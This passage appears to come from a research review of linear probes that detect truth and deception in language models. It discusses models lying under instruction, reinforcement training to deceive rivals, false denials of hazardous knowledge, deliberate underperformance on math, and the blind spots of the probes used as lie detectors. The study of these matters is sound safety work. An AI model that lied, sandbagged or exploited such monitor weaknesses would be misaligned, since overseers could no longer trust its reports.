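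### Is the information already in the output?

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most of this apparently hidden knowledge is also present in the output. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and a small edit had made the others invalid. The model answered YES every time. A linear probe still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, on logical structures it hadn't been trained on.

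The model's preference between its two possible answers is itself a linear readout. If $u_{\text{YES}}$ and $u_{\text{NO}}$ are the weight vectors that turn the last layer's activation $h_L$ into scores for the two words, the model says YES whenever

$$(u_{\text{YES}}-u_{\text{NO}})\cdot h_L>0.$$

This margin had an AUROC of 0.887. The model mostly ranked the conclusions correctly, but every margin was above zero, by an average of 4.6 standard deviations. Raising the threshold from zero increased accuracy from 50% to 81%, and adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the margin had an AUROC of 0.980 and the probe 0.989, so the probe added almost nothing.

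A misplaced threshold can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' results, because they compared rankings. The difference in tasks could matter, since Villuri and colleagues' model was given all the premises, while Gekhman and colleagues' models had to recall facts. The gap also varied by model, from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B. How much a probe adds to the output therefore seems to depend on the task and the model. A study needs to measure how well the output ranks answers before it attributes a probe's success to hidden knowledge.

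### Pushing activations along a truth direction

A second way to distinguish these accounts is to add the probe's direction to the model's activations. This should make true answers more likely if the direction represents truth, but should favor whichever answer the model already found most probable if it represents probability.

In 2023, Li and colleagues were among the first to use a truth direction to change a model's answers. On TruthfulQA, a probe of LLaMA-7B's activations was 40 percentage points more accurate than the answers the model wrote. They took this as evidence that the activations contain correct information that the model's answers don't reflect. But the two figures measure different tasks, and judging a supplied answer is often easier than producing one.

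Li and colleagues doubled the share of truthful answers from Alpaca by shifting each selected attention head by a fixed multiple of the standard deviation along its truthful direction. But TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, and stronger shifts made answers less helpful, so a rise in truthfulness alone doesn't show that the model used more of its knowledge. Li and colleagues also found small gains on three other benchmarks.

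Marks and Tegmark tested directions on data that had not been used to find them. They gave the model two labelled translations followed by an unlabelled one, then shifted the activations at the end of the unlabelled one. The table includes the reverse edit, from true to false, and results for the larger model. As before, a score of 1 means the model's verdict changed completely.

| Source of the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
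|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements and their negations | difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| City statements and their negations | logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text | difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text | logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

In the third row, a direction for likely text moved false translations most of the way to "true", even though it is a poor truth probe. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this worked because truth and probability are so closely correlated for translations, but they leave the question open. They edited only affirmative translations. Repeating the edits on negated ones, where the correlation is −0.89, would test this explanation, because a direction that works through probability should push those verdicts the wrong way.

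Ying and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with general and domain-specific directions from iterative nullspace projection. For 1,024 factual questions, they compared the right answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

$$\log P(\text{right}\mid q)-\log P(\text{wrong}\mid q).$$

Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are tiny, multiplying the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 1.05 and 0.93 respectively.

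Ying and colleagues think the general direction does harm because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. The pattern also partly fits the mass account. The domain-specific directions added about 0.10 where the model already strongly favoured the right answer, but had almost no effect where it favoured the wrong one. The gain came mostly from making the wrong answer less probable, and the directions rarely switched the model from the wrong answer to the right one.

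Yu and colleagues found that the same vector favored right answers on some questions and wrong answers on others. They computed it by averaging the difference between the activations for right and wrong answers, using questions where the right answer had more probability. They then added it to Gemma-3-4B's activations while the model scored answers to new questions about social bias and safety. Whichever answer had started with more probability gained more, even when it was the wrong one.

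This is good evidence that the vector does not push the model towards correct answers in general. It is weaker evidence against a belief direction, since pushing the model towards what it believes would also push it towards wrong answers where it is mistaken. The choice of source questions also matters. The vectors Yu and colleagues built from questions where the wrong answer had more probability mass pointed in nearly the opposite direction in a two-dimensional projection. A vector built from a balanced mixture might have behaved differently.

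### Why a readable direction may go unused

The direction that best detects a property may not be one that the rest of the model uses. Suppose each activation contains two numbers, both averaging 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The first varies a lot within each class (variance 1) and the second very little (variance 0.01), but later layers use only the first. The best linear probe gives the second number 100 times as much weight. Adding the probe's direction to the activations would therefore barely change the output, even though the probe separates true from false statements almost perfectly.

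Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied this difference with a family of directions that runs from such a probe to the plain difference of means:

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}}).$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives more weight to numbers that vary little within each class, as the probe in the example does, while a very large $\lambda$ gives the difference of means. In the example, a push of fixed length along the difference of means moves the first number by 0.71 of that length. A push of the same length along the direction for $\lambda=0.5$ moves it by 0.32, or 46% as much, and along the direction for $\lambda=0$, by 0.01.

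Sadeghi and Becker tested the whole family on truthfulness and sentiment in three chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means reached only 0.60 to 0.89. For steering, they compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally, because a stronger push can always change the output more. The difference of means steered better on TruthfulQA, where the best probe direction moved the model's preference for true over false answers only 21% to 64% as far.

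In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. But for sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, so the gap between a good probe and a good steering direction varies. A failure to steer along one direction doesn't show that the model doesn't use truth, since a different direction for the same property might work.

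Changing a model's output by pushing its activations along a direction also does not establish that the direction represents truth, as the likely-text direction showed. The difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the true and false examples, so it can change the output through probability, style or a tendency to say "yes".

Results also depend on what researchers measure after steering the model. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared probe and steering directions for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On data unlike the training set, logistic regression detected deception and high stakes best, and the difference of means steered best. For sycophancy, a difference-of-means probe detected best and a form of logistic regression steered best. Bajwa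 and Poesio suspect that the data caused this reversal, because their sycophantic and candid replies differed mostly in the last word. They computed the difference-of-means steering direction by averaging over whole replies, which would have diluted the signal.

They tested steering by shifting the model's activations on a transcript and asking it whether the assistant in the transcript was being deceptive. They also had the model write replies under steering, which another language model rated for deception from 1 to 10. On role-play scenarios, the strongest push along the difference of means moved the model's judgement about a third of the way from its verdict on honest transcripts to its verdict on deceptive ones. The ratings of its own replies moved by at most 1.3 points from a baseline of 6.7, and the replies became less coherent. Each rating averages only 24 replies, so this test could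 have missed a small effect. Marks and Tegmark likewise measured how their edits changed the model's verdict on a sentence it was given, and a direction that changes this verdict may do little to make the model's own statements more honest.

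## Why do truth probes fail when a model is told or trained to say something false?

Many truth probes fail because truth always coincided with something else in their training data, and the two no longer coincide when the model lies. When a model answers sincerely, the true answer is also the one the task calls for, so a probe trained only on sincere answers could learn to detect either. If it learns to detect the answer the task calls for, it scores false answers above true ones when the task calls for a lie. Other probes learn to detect deceptive instructions or particular wording instead.

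### Where deception probes succeed

Some probes detect deception very well. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on a contrast between honest and deceptive instructions, then tested them on strategic deception, in which a model misleads someone to achieve a goal. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999.

We can't tell from the training data alone what these probes detect. To train one of them, according to von Klinski and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues placed true scientific statements after an instruction to be honest and again after an instruction to be dishonest. Each statement was true both times, so the label depended only on the instruction. A probe trained this way could learn to detect that the context calls for deception without learning to tell whether a particular reply is a lie. Jayabahu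 found that probes can distinguish honest from deceptive instructions even when they read only inserted replies that give no answer.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) offers better evidence that probes can detect more than the instruction. Luikham gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scenarios with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so, and had another language model label the replies honest or deceptive. A probe trained on instructed deception separated the honest replies from the deceptive ones with an AUROC of 0.918, and a probe trained on these uninstructed replies reached 0.999 on the instructed ones. Differences between the scenarios explain little of this, because a probe applied to activations at the end of the prompt, before any reply, scored only 0.604 even when trained on the same kind of scenario.

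The 0.918 probe must therefore have used something in the replies, possibly including their wording. Luikham also trained probes on instructed deception to tell fabrication, omission and honesty apart, but they correctly identified only 16% of the uninstructed fabrications and 39% of the omissions.

### What changes under a deceptive instruction

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge simple statements as true or false under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. On affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's verdicts matched the facts 97% of the time under the truthful instruction and 10% under the deceptive one. Other models followed the deceptive instruction less often, and Mistral-7B's verdicts still matched the facts 92% of the time under it.

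Long and colleagues then trained linear probes on the last token before the verdict to predict the "True" or "False" that the instruction called for. The probes did well under all three instructions. Long and colleagues conclude that the model keeps the facts and that later layers switch the answer.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because a separate probe was trained for each instruction. If a model always lies, its true/false verdict is the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts the verdict also predicts the truth once the probe's sign is flipped. High accuracy under the deceptive instruction therefore can't show whether the activations contain the truth, the planned lie or both. Testing the same probe under both instructions, without retraining it, would at least have shown whether the direction changed sign.

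They also used sparse autoencoders, which represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. In Llama, the average feature activations under the deceptive instruction differed substantially from those under the truthful one, especially in layers 10 to 16. The averages under the truthful and neutral instructions remained very similar, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Some features were active almost only under one kind of instruction.

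But these averages include both true and false statements. A feature that only detected a deceptive instruction would behave the same way, so although the model's output clearly reversed, the experiment doesn't establish that its representation of truth did too.

### False denials of knowledge

Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench to test probes on lies that models write themselves and that contradict what the models say when nothing pushes them to lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as 72,863 honest and dishonest replies from four open models, divided into seven datasets. On most of the datasets, probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions performed near chance at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary replies.

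In the hardest dataset, the model is asked whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question. In most of the lies, it says it doesn't know the answer, though it has shown that it does. On these replies, the benchmark's probe for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, at layer 20 of 80, had an AUROC of 0.12.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tried to improve on this by using other classifiers, deeper layers and a wider variety of lies in the training data, including omissions and exaggerations. They tested Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at layers 20% and 66% of the way through the model.

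| Probe | Pretending to be human or AI, 20% / 66% depth | Denying hazardous knowledge, 20% / 66% depth |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.14 / 0.13 |
| Difference of means | 0.62 / 0.44 | 0.14 / 0.19 |
| Separate directions for truth and polarity | 0.73 / 0.80 | 0.14 / 0.15 |
| Quadratic classifier | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.16 / 0.12 |
| Trained on half of the same dataset | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 0.95 |

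The last row shows that the activations did contain a usable signal. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents a false denial of hazardous knowledge in the opposite way to an ordinary fabrication.

Wording offers a simpler explanation. Al Zami and colleagues point out that 125 of Llama's 139 lies in this dataset are denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of its 2,000 honest replies. A rule that called every denial a lie, without reading any activations, would have an AUROC of

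$$\frac12\left(1+\frac{125}{139}-\frac{135}{2000}\right)\approx 0.916.$$

The benchmark's probe scored 0.12, close to the 0.084 that a probe would get by scoring every denial as honest. It may therefore have been responding to "I don't know" rather than to a reversed representation of lying.

High scores on this dataset are just as hard to interpret. Al Zami and colleagues used the benchmark's recipe to train a probe at two layers of Llama, and its AUROC was 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. But when they scored 1,000 random directions at layer 40, the best 2.5% exceeded 0.926, so the trained probe was barely better than a lucky random direction. At the benchmark's threshold, the trained probe flagged none of the 139 lies.

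To remove the effect of wording, one comparison used only replies that consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The layer-40 probe had an AUROC of 0.779, and 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.733.

They also built a direction without using any lies. They contrasted questions whose answers the model knows with questions that nobody can answer, such as unrecorded details about real places, and put the same scripted denials after both. On the identical replies, this direction scored 0.793 for Llama. It also beat the random directions clearly in Mistral (0.840 against 0.755) and narrowly in Qwen, but not in Gemma, where they had only 34 lies to test. Activations can therefore help distinguish false denials from honest ones even when the wording is identical. However, the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, so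 some of this signal may come from the topic.

### The secret-bit game

Jayabahu identifies a cause of reversed scores unrelated to wording. In Jayabahu's game, the model's prompt contains a secret bit, either 0 or 1, and someone asks for it. The model should give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one.

| Who asks | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
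| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe only on ally trials. The secret bit and the prescribed answer are the same on every trial, so a "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" get identical labels and are the same probe. On rival trials, the two labels are always opposite. Every pair of trials that the probe ranks correctly by one label, it ranks incorrectly by the other, so

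$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}+\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}}=1.$$

For example, suppose a probe scores two rival trials with a secret bit of 1 at 0.2 and 0.6, and two with a secret bit of 0 at 0.5 and 0.9. The probe ranks the 1 above the 0 in only one of the four possible pairs (0.6 against 0.5), so its AUROC for truth is 0.25. The other three pairs are in the right order for the prescribed answer, so its AUROC for that answer is 0.75. A very low AUROC for truth on rival trials is therefore also a very high AUROC for the prescribed answer, and it doesn't show that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

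Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to reward Gemma-2-9B for telling allies the truth and lying to rivals, until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. The model answered with a letter, and the letters and their meanings changed from trial to trial, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting which letter the model was about to give. Across three separately trained copies of the model, final-layer probes trained on ally trials averaged an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials, with the secret bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations.

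The second set of probes could not have computed the bit from the planned answer and the identity of the person asking. The bit matches the planned answer when an ally asks and is the opposite when a rival asks, and no weighted sum of answer and identity gives that pattern. The activations must have represented the bit more directly.

Mathematically, this is the same problem that probes have with negation. The rival has the same effect as the word "not", and training on both ally and rival trials cancels the unwanted signal, just as training on both affirmative and negated statements does. But probes for city statements get negations wrong in early layers and recover later. In the cases where Jayabahu's ally-trained probes reversed, they were perfect on rival trials at earlier layers and began to fail around the middle of the network. This would make sense if later activations mainly reflect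 the answer the model is about to give.

Not every ally-trained probe reversed. Those for a Llama model and a Mistral model scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials, respectively. Neither model had learned the game properly, and both gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. So the identical labels can explain a reversal but don't guarantee one.

### How far the game generalises

The probes behind the 0.006 and 1.000 results differed in two ways. The training data for the probes trained on both kinds of trial included examples of lying, and it also had 700 examples instead of about 350. Jayabahu didn't compare training sets of equal size. Doubling the number of ally trials couldn't have shown which of the two labels was intended, but it might have changed the direction the probe learned.

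A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so a probe that recovers it may be reading a copy of the prompt instead of anything the model has judged to be true. Jayabahu tried a version in which the model has to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. When Gemma-2-9B was told to lie to rivals, probes trained on both kinds of trial were at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers. A bit copied from the prompt was readable by layer 4, so copying can't easily explain the later signal. But the models lied less reliably in this version. One run produced lies on only 54.5% of rival trials, and three attempts to teach the behaviour by reinforcement learning failed.

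There is also little evidence that the model uses the direction these probes find. When Jayabahu added it to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model, at most 2 answers in 1,000 became truthful. The remedy also requires labelled examples of the model lying, which are unavailable to someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught in a lie.

### Retrained and frozen probes

Researchers often train a new probe for each prompt and compare the scores. Jayabahu shows how misleading this can be, using 15 versions of an instruction to Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals. Jayabahu trained a probe only on the ally trials of one version and applied it unchanged to the other 14. For comparison, Jayabahu also trained a separate probe for each of those 14, using only that version's ally trials.

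Retraining the probes made some instructions appear to reverse the model's representation of truth. On rival trials, the retrained probes' AUROCs for truth ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe's ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. For one version of the instruction, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so no test on ally trials could have revealed the reversal.

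A probe can also mislead when it is reused on a new task without retraining. Jayabahu trained probes on the stated bit and applied them unchanged to the queue task in the reward-trained Gemma model. Their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes retrained on the queue task reached 1.000. So the direction that worked for the stated bit was not a general truth direction.

### Playing someone who is wrong

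Von Klinski and colleagues studied false statements that models make while playing a character. They wrote prompts for 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They then asked three open models yes–no questions, once with a persona prompt and once with the usual prompt for a helpful assistant. After checking the answers by hand, they had 8,916 responses, half of them true and half false.

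A probe that only recognised the prompt would get a perfect score on this test, because every false response follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. They therefore also placed both responses to each question after the same persona prompt. For instance, the conspiracy theorist says in one copy that the Moon landing was real and in the other that the government faked it.

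They evaluated eight earlier probes and an adapted version of one of them. To find out what these probes had learned, they built three further tests in which truth conflicts with another property:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt make the false answer more probable than the true one.
- **Persona belief:** the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and the prompt allows it to agree or disagree with her.
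- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer breaks the rule, as "(13)", and the false one follows it, as "[11]".

The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

| Training data for the probe | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True facts after honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
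| Role-play with an incentive to deceive (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt (Cundy) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus orders to answer falsely (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

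The probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.862 to slightly below chance once the prompts no longer differed, as one would expect if it had learned to recognise deceptive contexts. The same probe scored 0.819 when von Klinski and colleagues placed both ready-made responses after the assistant prompt, so inserting such responses was not the main problem. Cooney's probe scored 0.991 in that test.

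Von Klinski and colleagues attribute much of the failure to compliance and likelihood, since a true answer from a model playing a flat-earther disobeys the prompt and is improbable. Their table only partly supports this, because two of the probes that did worst on the compliance test, with scores of 0.032 and 0.105, still did well under the persona prompt. The compliance test used a rule about brackets, and obeying such a rule may have little in common with staying in character.

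The new probe is better evidence because it uses logistic regression, like the adapted probe in the row above, and differs mainly in its training data. Von Klinski and colleagues added examples in which the model is told always to answer "No" and is then asked, for instance, whether oxygen has the symbol O. They labelled "Yes" as true even though it disobeyed the instruction and was very improbable. This resembles adding rival trials in Jayabahu's game. Under the persona prompt, the AUROC rose from 0.885 to 0.976 in Llama and from 0.215 to 0.988 in Gemma 4 31B. The new training data also included an extra topic, but this doesn't explain the gain, since a version without it scored 0.975 in Llama.

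The new probe's perfect score on the compliance test is less impressive because its training data deliberately pitted truth against compliance. The probe also does worse on some fictional worlds. In Gemma 3 27B, its AUROC was 0.693 for a Harry Potter wizard under the persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the training data of language models contains so much text about such worlds that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real world.

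Other confounders probably remain. In Gemma 4, Cooney's probe scored at least 0.990 on all three tests but only 0.171 when the true and false responses followed the same persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues don't know what reversed the probe's ranking, but it must have been something other than likelihood, compliance or a persona's stated belief.

### Is the probe right about the persona?

When a model plays a flat-earther, a probe that scores "the Earth is flat" as true may not be making a mistake. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe a language model as something like an author who can write many characters, including the helpful assistant. They think it makes more sense to attribute beliefs to a character than to the model that simulates it. On this view, a sincere flat-earther who makes this claim isn't lying, and the probe has correctly detected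 the character's belief.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) warn in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change what it believes, or lead it to role-play without intending to deceive anyone. Cooney also warns that some role-play prompts may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief. If so, some responses in these datasets are wrongly labeled as lies.

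Von Klinski and colleagues avoid the dispute by counting a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the assistant says by default, whatever the persona believes, because the falsehood can harm a user either way. That definition is reasonable for a safety monitor. But a probe that scores low on their persona test has failed to track the assistant's default beliefs, and may still track the persona's.

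The speaker's-belief explanation doesn't cover the other failures. In the secret-bit game, the model has to know the bit to give a rival the wrong one, so a probe that read the speaker's belief should have scored close to 1, not 0.006. A prompt that asks for square brackets wouldn't make a speaker believe that 7 + 6 is 11. A model that falsely denies knowing a hazardous answer presumably still knows it.

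The test with Nora also counts against this explanation for some probes. Cooney's probe scored 0.993 on it in Llama, so it didn't follow Nora's false belief, yet it fell to 0.328 under the persona prompts. This evidence is limited because the prompt describes what Nora believes without asking the model to speak for her. The adapted probe for statements in chat format also varied between models, scoring 0.791 on this test in Llama but 0.000 in Gemma 3, where it ranked every answer that agreed with Nora above every answer that didn't.

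Sturgeon and colleagues provide some evidence that probe readings differ between role-play and a change of belief. When Llama 3.3 70B played historical figures, the role affected its truth readings slightly, and they fell further for false claims the figure would have rejected than for false claims the figure would have believed. But even after fine-tuning on in-character answers, the readings for the figures' false beliefs rose by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one.

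Sturgeon and colleagues compared this with a copy of the model that narrow fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. In that copy, probe readings for false claims about historical evils, such as denials of atrocities, rose by 0.28. When a user challenged false claims the copy had apparently made, it stood by 56% of them, compared with 14% for the models fine-tuned to play a character. The readings came from retrained probes, but probes trained on the original model showed shifts at least as large in the misaligned copy, so retraining did not create the difference.

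## Does the answer depend on which model is probed?

The answer depends on the model, but researchers often can't tell which feature of the model matters. Probes tend to do better in more capable models, and results also vary with the model's family and its stage of training. These comparisons also depend on how researchers build the probe. In one test of a closely related kind of probe, the choice of prompt mattered far more than the choice of model.

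### Size and capability

Marks and Tegmark argue that linear representations of truth emerge as models grow. As part of their evidence, they plotted activations for "larger than" and "smaller than" number comparisons along the two axes on which the activations varied most. In LLaMA-2-7B, the smallest model, sentences clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained "eighty". True and false sentences separated only in the two larger models, and they separated in the same direction for both kinds of comparison only in the largest. The plots show only two axes, so the smallest model could still represent truth along another.

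In Bao and colleagues' negation test, probes did worst on Llama-2-7B and best on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But they did as well on Llama-3.1-8B as on the larger, older Llama-2-13B, so capability may matter more than size. Haller and colleagues found Llama-3.1-70B the least robust to altered wording, though the units of their measure are unclear.

Cooney compared a much wider range of models, 31 open ones with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. The models answered trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that induced lying, for instance through pressure, role-play or a direct order. Cooney used only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so a wrong answer was unlikely to be an honest mistake.

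Two of the four lie detectors use the model's activations. One follows Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method of contrasting honest and dishonest instructions, and the other uses the activation at the model's yes or no answer to "did you lie?" A third detector uses the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. The fourth is another language model that reads the transcript, including any written reasoning.

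All four did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between balanced accuracy and a composite benchmark index. The table gives some results for the two activation probes.

| Model | Capability index | Instruction probe | "Did you lie?" probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| GLM-4.7 | 42 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 27 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
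| Qwen3 32B | 16 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 4B | 14 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Model size doesn't reliably predict how well a probe will do. Both probes did better on Qwen3.5 4B than on Llama 3.3 70B or the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6. Which models are easiest to probe also depends on the probe, since Gemma 4 31B ties for the best score with one and for the worst with the other.

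The upward trend has several possible causes. Cooney used ordinary replies to set the threshold for every detector except the one that reads the transcript, and that threshold may suit capable models better. Weaker models may also follow an order to lie less reliably, which would put mislabelled replies in their test data. The results also aren't strictly about linear decodability, because Cooney chose the best layer and classifier for each model, and the candidate classifiers included a small nonlinear network.

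### Models trained to lie

The experiments above used prompts instructing the model to lie. Cooney's 13 models with hidden beliefs are instead fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5 27B and Qwen3.6 27B. One believes the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender, and another deliberately underperforms on math questions in English.

Cooney tested whether the belief was more than a memorised phrase by giving the gender models new tasks, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The outputs matched the trained belief in 78% of these cases for models based on Qwen3.6 and 60% for those based on Qwen3.5.

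Cooney trained new detectors for each of these models, but the three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning did much worse here than on prompted lies. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
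| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The instruction probe's AUROC of 0.75 means it still ranked most lies correctly, and its accuracy was poor because its threshold was in the wrong place. The two activation probes seem to fail for different reasons. When Cooney prompted the original Qwen3.5 27B to keep the gender secret, the instruction probe's balanced accuracy was just as poor, at 0.50, so fine-tuning can't be the main cause of its failure. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning is the likelier cause of its decline.

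The detector that reads the reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney had kept only transcripts whose reasoning revealed the belief. The experiment also used only two closely related base models, so it can't show whether trained lies become easier to detect as models improve.

The base model can also affect the labels. Many studies of lying use Llama 3.3 70B. Cooney asked it 160 questions about four hidden behaviours that it didn't have, and 31 of its answers were false confessions, compared with one for Qwen3.5 27B and four for Qwen3.6 27B. Studies that rely on Llama's self-reports will therefore have more labelling errors.

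### Models from the same family

Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, asked whether a fine-tuned model keeps truth-related information in the same attention heads as the model it was built from. They gave models a passage or picture, a question and an answer, then trained a linear probe on each head to tell right answers from wrong ones. An answer counted as right if it was faithful to the passage or picture, which can differ from being true about the world. They scored each head by its probe's accuracy on held-out examples.

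The researchers then correlated the scores of heads in matching positions in two models. The correlations ranged from about 0.77 to 0.98 between a base model and its descendants, such as Vicuna-7B and the image-reading LLaVA-1.5, on comparable data. They fell to between 0.51 and 0.64 in the Vicuna family when the two models were probed with different datasets, and were only 0.04 to 0.08 between Vicuna-7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B. The strong correlations within families are unsurprising, because fine-tuning had barely changed the weights of the attention heads.

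The weak correlation between families is less informative, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Suppose three heads in a layer score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. Renumbering them, along with their weights, doesn't change the model's computation, but it could reorder the scores to 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, which have a correlation of −0.5 with the original list. Two unrelated models could therefore have equally good heads and still show no correlation. However, the correlation would have been somewhat higher if both models tended to have their best heads in the same layers, so the result suggests that they also differ in which layers contain those heads.

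To allow for differences in how the two models arrange information, Choi and colleagues rotated Vicuna's probe weights to match Mistral's as closely as possible and applied the rotated probes to Mistral. The correlation with Mistral's own head scores rose from 0.10 to 0.31, which they take as evidence that the families partly share this information but express it differently. However, they fitted the rotation to Mistral's own trained probes, which could itself produce some of the increase. Fitting the same kind of rotation to probes trained on random labels would show how much.

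They also used head scores from base models to choose which heads to amplify in the models' descendants. In LLaVA-NeXT, this raised accuracy at judging whether a photograph contained an object from 87.7% to 88.3%, while random adjustments lowered it to 87.1%. In Vicuna-7B, using scores from its base model, LLaMA-2-7B, raised accuracy at judging supplied answers from 38.9% to 48.5%, still slightly below chance.

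Inheritance between related models matters to the wider disagreement mainly because their results aren't independent evidence. If a probe works in a base model and again in a lightly fine-tuned copy, that is closer to one success than to two.

### Before and after chat training

Pretraining creates the signal that truth probes detect. Bao and colleagues replaced Llama-3.1-8B's weights with random ones and trained probes on statements about animals. The probes' AUROCs were 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the original model, so the wording of the statements alone can't explain the perfect scores.

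Chat training, which turns a pretrained base model into an assistant, seems to change how truth signals relate to one another. Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth and tested them on sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 for the base versions of both the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but only 0.62 for the larger chat model and 0.59 for the smaller one. They conclude that chat training moves the representation of sycophantic lying away from those of other kinds of falsehood, and suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

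The shift is less clear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, where the gap appeared only when Ying and colleagues penalized large probe weights more strongly than in their main experiments. A stronger penalty makes a probe rely less on directions along which activations barely vary, so the gap may be limited to directions along which they vary more.

A base model and a chat model are harder to compare because they will defer to a supposed expert on different questions, and so produce different lies. If each model is tested on its own lies, the test sets differ. If both are tested on the chat model's lies, the base model is reading text it didn't write. Even a real shift in the activations could be a result of learning to agree with users rather than a cause of it.

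Chat training doesn't generally make truth harder to decode. In Bao and colleagues' negation test, the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B passed on one more topic than the base version, and there was no difference between the base and chat versions of the three smaller models.

### Is the score a property of the model?

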